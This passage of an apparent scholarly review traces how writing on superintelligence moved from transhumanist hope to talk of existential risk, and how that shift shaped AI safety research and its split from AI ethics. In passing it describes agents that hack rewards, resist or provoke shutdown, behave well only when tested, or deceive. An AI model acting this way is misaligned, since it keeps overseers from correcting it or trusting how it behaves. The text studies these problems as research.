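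There is good evidence for a milder version of the claim, that Bostrom and Yudkowsky dropped the word "singularity" partly to sound respectable, although they had changed their judgement of the danger years earlier.

### The TESCREAL bundle

In the journal *First Monday*, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) trace the movement's origins further back. They group seven overlapping ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread intelligence through space, and the Rationalists are the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI and descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They accuse the movement of using the language of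 "safety" to evade accountability, and want researchers to build testable systems for defined tasks.

Their argument relies on the history of the ideas and on the writings of prominent members. A 1957 essay by the biologist Julian Huxley, who was also a eugenicist, popularised the word "transhumanism". *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) cites two later documents that Torres had used. One is a 1996 email to the Extropians' mailing list in which Bostrom claimed that white people were more intelligent than black people. The other is *Existential Risks*, in which he listed "dysgenic" pressures, the idea that less intelligent people might have more children than others. Bostrom apologised for the email in 2023, though Grba complains that he did not withdraw the claim about race.

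These documents can help readers judge how far to trust Bostrom's views on which futures are desirable, but they do not explain why he came to fear superintelligence. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, says the question behind the work is what motivates people to build AGI, which is different from why they fear it.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) summarises Gebru and Torres as arguing that the bundle, like many religions, depends on a contrast between utopia and apocalypse, and that the threat of apocalypse spurs its members to build superintelligence before anybody else does. This argument fits the Singularity Institute's plan of 2000 and the founding of some AI companies, but not the members who want everyone to stop building it. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares MIRI with techno-optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who regard fear and regulation as the enemy.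 Gebru and Torres put both Yudkowsky and Andreessen in the bundle. If the same ideas can lead Yudkowsky to demand a ban and Andreessen to treat delay as deadly, they can't by themselves explain a change from hope to fear.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, thinks the label describes assumptions that the two sides share. Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree that AI will matter enormously and the future will soon be very strange, much as Republicans and Democrats agree that citizens should elect their leaders. Brennan objects that Torres treats people who accept one of the seven beliefs as if they accepted them all, even though many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Globaia, in a simplified guide to the article, does note that not everybody associated with these ideologies holds all the views.

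According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), some researchers in AI ethics argue that these origins undermine the legitimacy of work on alignment, but an argument's origins do not determine whether its premises are true. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) made the case for attention to the risk without referring to posthumans. He argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing the eight billion people alive today is an expected loss of eight million lives. Readers can check that arithmetic without trusting Price, who is not neutral because he helped to found the Cambridge centre on existential risk.

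A claim's origins matter more when readers have to rely on somebody's judgement. Nobody can derive the one-in-a-thousand figure from agreed facts, and a forecaster who has spent years in a community that expects superintelligence may set the figure too high. Readers can sensibly discount such forecasts somewhat and look for estimates from people with different backgrounds.

Many of the later signatories had different backgrounds. Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* lists Hinton, Bengio, the American congressman Ted Lieu and the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid among the 2023 signatories. None of the four had been prominent in transhumanism. Gleiberman could answer that they had absorbed the idea from prominent transhumanists, or from organisations with the same donors. That is quite possible, and Russell's centre at Berkeley had a large grant from Open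 Philanthropy. But in that case the idea spread through persuasion or funding, and the signatories were not taking part in a rebranding.

Many transhumanists were also slow to take up the supposed strategy. A writer for IEET, an institute Bostrom and Hughes helped create, found Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* suggests that an investigation that found the dangers outweighed the benefits would seem to contravene transhumanist ideology. The philosopher Nyholm, commenting on a book by the transhumanist Stefan Sorgner, still had to urge transhumanists to consider existential risks as well as benefits.

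### Changing politics and criticism from within

Taillandier explains the change without assuming that anyone was deceptive. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* (2021) examines libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of the posthuman future. Transhumanists have variously hoped for revolutionary change, for gradual progress through the ethical use of enhancement, and for the long-term preservation of intelligence and civilisation against existential risks. The last hope is conservative in that its supporters mainly want to prevent a loss.

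On this view, the shift to risk was partly a political change inside transhumanism. A danger that only governments could control was easier to take seriously for people who already wanted public oversight than for Extropians who distrusted governments. This fits the late 1990s, when Bostrom and Hughes were moving away from the Extropians. Politics explains Yudkowsky's change less well, because he was still planning to evade regulation in 2000 and became worried soon afterwards by thinking about how to program a goal. Taillandier's sources are texts, so they are better evidence of which visions existed than of why people moved from one to another.

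Two scholars inside the field, writing from Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the Cambridge centre, have agreed with much of the outside criticism. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that a "techno-utopian approach" had dominated the study of existential risk from its beginnings. This approach combines transhumanism, longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total amount of wellbeing. In a later version of the paper, they objected that it is undemocratic for a field that speaks for all humanity to define its subject by values most people do not share.

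Alongside their criticism, they called the study of global catastrophes "vital", which counts against the idea that the subject is only a way to promote transhumanism. They proposed separating the analysis of how a catastrophe could happen from the ethics of extinction and the question of which future societies would be good. A scholar could then study the collapse of civilisation without deciding whether a world that never colonises space has failed.

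Cremer and Kemp also said that some senior scholars had tried to prevent publication because they feared offending donors, although Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, responded publicly that he would be glad to fund criticism of this kind. If scholars do hold back, funding could help a framing spread even when no donor asks for it, because people who doubt the framing would publish less.

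### Famous names

Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, studied public warnings about AI made between 2014 and 2018 by people known for their work in other fields. Galanos calls these people "expanding experts", traces how their statements affected policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and finds that actual AI experts were largely absent from the debate. The references in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) give dates for some of the best-known events. The physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists published a warning in April 2014. In October 2014, Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and by January 2015 he was giving $10 million for research on keeping AI friendly.

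The dates match when the idea spread to newspapers and governments. They are weaker evidence about academic opinion, because the celebrities were partly passing on scholars' views. Russell was one of Hawking's co-authors, and Musk had recommended *Superintelligence* to his followers in August 2014. Musk also paid for the research that followed, so the effects of his fame and his money are hard to separate.

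Fame was not enough in 2000, when Joy's essay attracted a great deal of attention but no comparable academic movement followed. It also had little visible effect on the typical AI researcher in 2023. Hinton and Bengio had far better credentials than Hawking to discuss neural networks, yet researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change.

Some critics think the heads of AI companies had their own reasons to sound alarmed. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that executives use talk of the end of civilisation to distract from harm their products already do. Grba adds that large companies can present themselves as the only ones responsible enough to deserve a licence. These motives are plausible and could have amplified the warnings of 2023, but they can't explain warnings made before those companies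 existed, or by academics who want the companies to stop. AlgorithmWatch also points out that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks, which suggests that stressing a product's dangers is not an obvious way to sell it.

Science fiction probably shaped the speculation too, as Grba thinks, since Vinge wrote novels and Yudkowsky reached one of his main conclusions while planning a story. But it was at least as influential among the hopeful writers of the 1990s, so it can't explain why they became less hopeful.

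### Telling the explanations apart

Sincere argument and rebranding are rival explanations for the main origin of the risk framing, but most of the other explanations can be true together. Transhumanists were among the few people who took superintelligence seriously in 2000, and because they wanted it, they had strong reason to study its dangers. They were therefore likely to notice those dangers first. Donors and institutes could then have sustained interest in the subject until deep learning made it seem urgent, and famous people could have brought it to a wider public. The nanotechnology comparison and Joy's experience suggest that arguments and fame would not have changed the framing without progress in AI.

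Private letters and internal memos from about 1998 to 2005 would best test whether the new framing was rebranding. If they showed Bostrom or Yudkowsky telling friends that the danger was small while stressing it in public, Gleiberman's case would be much stronger. The evidence so far points the other way, because Yudkowsky first circulated his work on Friendly AI among fellow Extropians, who did not need reassurance that transhumanism was respectable.

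To measure the effect of funding, researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant for AI safety with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should have been about equally worried at the start. If the winners later wrote much more about catastrophe, the money probably made a difference. Measuring the effect of progress in AI would require asking the same researchers the same questions shortly before and after a major advance. Existing surveys mostly question different people each time, a year or more apart.

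An experiment could separate the effect of arguments from the effect of prestige. Researchers would randomly assign AI scientists to read a short case for the danger, a statement that Hinton was worried, both, or neither. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average estimate of the risk was 5 percent in the group that read neither, 9 percent with only the argument, 6 percent with only Hinton's name, and 10 percent with both. The argument would then have raised the estimate by four percentage points and Hinton's name by one. The experiment would measure what persuades scientists today, when most of them have already heard of the danger. The relative influence of arguments and prestige could have been quite different in 2014.

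## What has the change done to research agendas?

In the 1990s, writers on superintelligence mostly asked when it would arrive, how to build it and whether humans could merge with it. Bostrom compared supercomputers with the brain, Vinge proposed connecting computers to nerves, and by 2000 Yudkowsky was planning a software project. Researchers now ask how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, how to test them for dangerous abilities and how governments should regulate them. They still make forecasts, but often to estimate how long people have to prepare.

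*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* describes two changes in research agendas. After about 2000, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others treated a future AI as a rational agent that maximises some quantity, and asked what could go wrong with its instructions. From about 2014, researchers increasingly ran experiments on real systems.

A problem about an off switch is typical of the theoretical work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine expects 10 points from doing its job. If a shutdown is worth 0 points to it, it will stop people from pressing the switch. If a shutdown is worth 20, it will misbehave until they press it. If a shutdown is worth exactly 10, the machine can gamble on a plan with an even chance of 20 points or none, and provoke a shutdown whenever the plan fails. That gives it 15 points on average, so it prefers the gamble to doing its job safely. Nate Soares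 and several colleagues showed that every choice of value has some drawback of this kind.

In 2014 Soares and Benja Fallenstein collected such questions in a research agenda for MIRI, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Few machine learning researchers could have tested an answer to any of these questions on the systems they had.

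### The worry restated as a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned much of the worry into ordinary machine learning problems. They imagined a robot that cleans an office, and described five ways in which it could go wrong:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
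- Scalable oversight: people can check its work only occasionally, so it never learns to throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones.
- Unsafe exploration: while trying out new ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it learns habits in an office that are dangerous in a factory.

The vase example is much like Bostrom's paperclips, in that both objectives leave out something people value. Suppose the robot earns 10 points by going straight through the vase and 9 by taking the slower route around it. A robot that maximizes only points will break the vase. Its programmers can subtract 5 points for a broken vase, but they would also have to think of everything else it might damage.

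Amodei and colleagues considered several general remedies and found problems with each. Programmers could penalise any change from the room's starting state, but the robot would then try to stop people from moving the chairs. They could instead penalise only differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. This is better, but doing nothing can be harmful, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

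Programmers could also penalise the robot for having influence over its surroundings. Empowerment, a standard measure of influence, captures how precisely an agent can control what happens. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. The penalty might even lead the robot to smash a vase so that it no longer has the ability to smash it later.

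### What the restatement gained and hid

A graduate student could work on these problems without having an opinion about the singularity. This mattered in 2016, when many AI researchers didn't want to discuss the long term. Introducing an interview with Amodei in *Transcript*, Conn (2016) recalled that researchers at that summer's White House symposia on AI often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues.

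Amodei and colleagues gave these researchers a way into AI safety research. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents usefully, and cited Davis's critical review of *Superintelligence* in support. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the blog post announcing their paper, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

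"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had closer ties to that earlier discussion than this suggests. Amodei and colleagues put the "Futurist Community" of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes under a separate heading, and distinguished its philosophical work from their own empirical approach. But one of the co-authors, Paul Christiano, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, and the acknowledgements thank Legg and Karnofsky. Amodei and colleagues disclosed these links and said that their work should help with long-term risks as well as immediate ones. They had changed the examples and methods much more than the underlying concern.

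Four years later, this way of writing was the norm. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger remarked that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. They found no direct discussion of it in *Concrete Problems*, in Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, or in the research priorities attached to the 2015 open letter. They suggested four reasons:

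- Existential safety involves so many people that it is a difficult aim for any single researcher.
- Computer scientists were not used to writing about the harm their work might do.
- Most of the relevant research also helps with smaller problems, which make more concrete examples.
- The subject reminded academics of science fiction.

Critch and Krueger saw the overlap with smaller problems as an advantage, because it lets people with different worries work together. But readers often can't tell which worry motivated a paper on reward hacking, which is one reason safety's growing share of conference papers is hard to interpret.

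The restatement also made it easy to overlook the assumption that a method which works on today's systems will keep working on much more capable ones. Critch and Krueger warned that methods which fail to carry over could give people a false sense of security. MIRI's researchers had tried to avoid this by setting a far higher standard. In the same year as *Concrete Problems*, Taylor et al. (2016) proposed looking for guarantees such as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." Hardly any real system could meet that standard, so their agenda was harder to test. The agenda in *Concrete Problems* was easier to test, but its results might not apply to more capable systems. For example, teaching a robot not to break vases reveals little about how to handle a machine that behaves well because it knows people are testing it.

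Some dangers do not involve accidents. A cleaning robot with a perfect objective, for example, could still put a cleaner out of work. Critch and Krueger objected that *Concrete Problems* says little about deliberate misuse, or about conditions such as a race between developers that could make people reckless. Their own twenty-nine research directions include looking for economic roles in which nobody would have much incentive to replace a person with a machine.

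### The split from AI ethics

While safety researchers were adopting more ordinary examples, researchers in AI ethics were studying harm that AI systems were already causing. They ask, for instance, whether facial recognition works worse for some groups of people, and who is responsible when an algorithm wrongly rejects someone. Their field draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science.

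Critics often describe AI safety as insular. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a 2026 co-authorship study by Roytburg and Miller, is the largest test of this claim. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They classified a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise, and found that only 9.5 percent were mixed.

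Roytburg and Miller classified authors by their papers and mapped the co-authorship network of the 4,564 who had at least two papers. Overall, 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties joined people in the same group. The share was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers.

The overall figure is higher than both groups' figures because a tie between the groups lowers both of their figures but counts only once in the total. The percentages fit a network with about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between them. Safety's figure is then 277/377, the ethics figure is 214/314, and the overall figure is 491/591. If people chose co-authors regardless of group, and the groups were about the same size, roughly half of the ties would be within a group.

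Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one subject, but this can't be quite right. By their definition, an ethics researcher who co-writes one safety paper becomes a mixed author. Two exclusive authors from opposite sides could therefore never share a paper, and homophily among exclusive authors would be 100 percent. Roytburg and Miller must have assigned at least some mixed authors to a side, but they don't explain how. This matters because mixed authors make up 51 percent of the network.

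Part of the separation comes from the method. The labels depend on people's papers, and co-authors share papers, so they tend to get similar labels. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks in which they had shuffled the labels or the ties, but neither comparison corrects for this.

Their finding that a few "bridge" authors connect the two fields is also weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure is still 53 percent when the labels are shuffled, because a few prolific authors connect almost everybody in this network, whatever they work on.

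The split is real, but the study doesn't show that safety researchers are mainly responsible for it. When Roytburg and Miller removed the hundred best-connected authors, homophily was slightly higher among ethics researchers (75.9 percent) than among safety researchers (74.4 percent). The data begin in 2020, so they can't show whether the risk framing caused the split, and two groups with such different training might have kept apart anyway.

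### Different subjects or different reasons?

Some scholars think the division has more to do with labels than with research. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, found by November 2023, and sorted them by the kind of risk each one addresses. The largest group is about noise and outliers, meaning errors a system makes when its data are faulty or unusual. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, includes the few papers that directly discuss existential risk.

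Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues the kind of work engineers have long done on aircraft and medicines. They also warned that equating AI safety with existential risk may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field, and lead people who reject predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general.

The review's search method partly determined this result. It required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and statisticians routinely use "robust" for methods that cope with noisy data. It also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. The review is therefore good evidence that much safety research does not depend on the existential argument, but poor evidence of what motivates the people who call themselves AI safety researchers.

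In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defended a broad definition, under which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This would include work on both biased algorithms and machines that seek power. They rejected a definition limited to catastrophes from future systems, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on present ones. They also rejected treating AI safety as a branch of engineering, because that would leave out philosophical work such as Bostrom's.

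In one argument, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compared two papers that report nearly the same experiments. Only one paper adds that its results will help to control more capable systems in future. If AI safety means preventing future catastrophes, only that paper counts as safety research, although both contribute the same findings. They called this gatekeeping, since the researchers most likely to add the claim are those who already accept that definition.

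They are right about the experiments, but a broader definition would not settle what to study first. They want the field to choose projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and they suspect that work on catastrophes would not rank first. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could accept the same definition and rule and still spend nearly everything on preventing extinction.

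In a larger comparison, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Both fields study misleading benchmarks, malicious use, weak regulation and the difficulty of understanding how a model reaches its answers. But ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that people can challenge a decision or hold somebody responsible for it, while safety researchers want to prevent the system from failing.

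Ethics and safety research hardly overlap on other subjects. Ethics researchers study environmental inequality, management by algorithm and data collection without consent. Safety researchers study self-improving machines, collusion between AI agents, and models whose stated reasoning differs from what produced the answer. They also almost never use participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help to design or assess it. This is a more specific form of the complaint about insularity, and the co-authorship figures could not have shown it.

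Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two sets of papers have become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers, though they caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more similar. The ethics papers all come from two conferences, while most of the safety papers come from a list of laboratories, research groups and individual researchers, so some of the differences between the two sets may reflect who publishes where.

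### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Many people in AI ethics, including Gebru and Torres, have a more serious complaint than insularity. Like critics of the 2023 statements, they object that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from present harm. Price quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing current issues.

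Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

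Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one topic: existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. The fourth read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

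Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase could easily be due to chance after accounting for the number of hypotheses tested. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

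One result does favour the complaint, but it was probably a fluke. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

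These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, though years of alarming coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, research funding involves a tradeoff that public concern doesn't, because a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both alignment and fairness.

Whether fairness research loses anything depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Suppose a donor who is interested in AI only because they fear extinction gives $10 million to alignment. That money might otherwise have gone to pandemic research, in which case fairness research loses nothing. If a government agency moves $10 million to alignment from its existing AI ethics budget, fairness research loses the full amount. Donors such as Tallinn probably fit the first case better, but Hoes and Gilardi's results don't show how common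 the second is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list funding's influence on the division as an open question.

Counts of conference papers give a rough indication that safety research has not crowded out ethics research. Roytburg and Miller found 2,959 pure ethics papers and 2,874 pure safety papers across twelve conferences. The yearly total for both fields, including mixed papers, grew from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. But three of the conferences specialise in ethics or safety, which may affect the balance, and nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without the alarm about extinction.

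### What would more capable machines have prompted anyway?

Advances in AI would have put robustness, misuse and reliability on research agendas even if nobody had predicted a catastrophe. A company that sells a chatbot needs it to follow instructions, avoid inventing facts and refuse to help criminals. Governments would have wanted tests before hospitals or power stations relied on AI.

The effect of the risk framing is clearest where researchers studied a problem before any machine had it. Soares and his colleagues analysed the off switch when no AI system was aware of having one. Others began asking how people could supervise machines with greater knowledge than their own, while people could still check most of what machines did. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a debate in which one AI defends its answer against another and a person picks the winner. They hoped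 that a person who could not have found the right answer might still recognise the better argument.

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested a way to test such methods without waiting for superintelligence. Experimenters choose a subject on which the model has more knowledge than its supervisor but less than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good answers from the model, and the expert then marks them. A commercial laboratory would have had little reason to invent this test just to improve its products at the time.

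*Concrete Problems* describes a sizeable literature on safe exploration and distributional shift, which engineers had studied for ordinary reasons. It describes much less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking, the problems that come from giving a machine the wrong objective. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been writing about those problems, so the risk framing probably contributed most there.

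The effect of concern about risk is harder to judge in the case of training models on human preferences. Christiano, Amodei, Legg and several colleagues published an influential version of the method in 2017, and all three men had been thinking about the dangers of advanced AI. The method later helped companies turn language models into useful assistants, so this safety research also helped make AI more profitable. Those companies would have had strong commercial reasons to develop something like it anyway, so concern about risk probably made it arrive sooner.

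The same is probably true of research on deceptive models. Now that some models can tell tests from real use, any developer who relies on tests has a reason to study the problem. People who took Bostrom's treacherous turn seriously began studying it earlier. But very few of the safety papers at the leading machine learning conferences are about deception or control. In most of the others, such as those on interpretability, the influence of the risk framing is hard to separate from that of better machines. Dates alone aren't enough to do it, because *Superintelligence* came out just two years after the breakthrough in deep learning.
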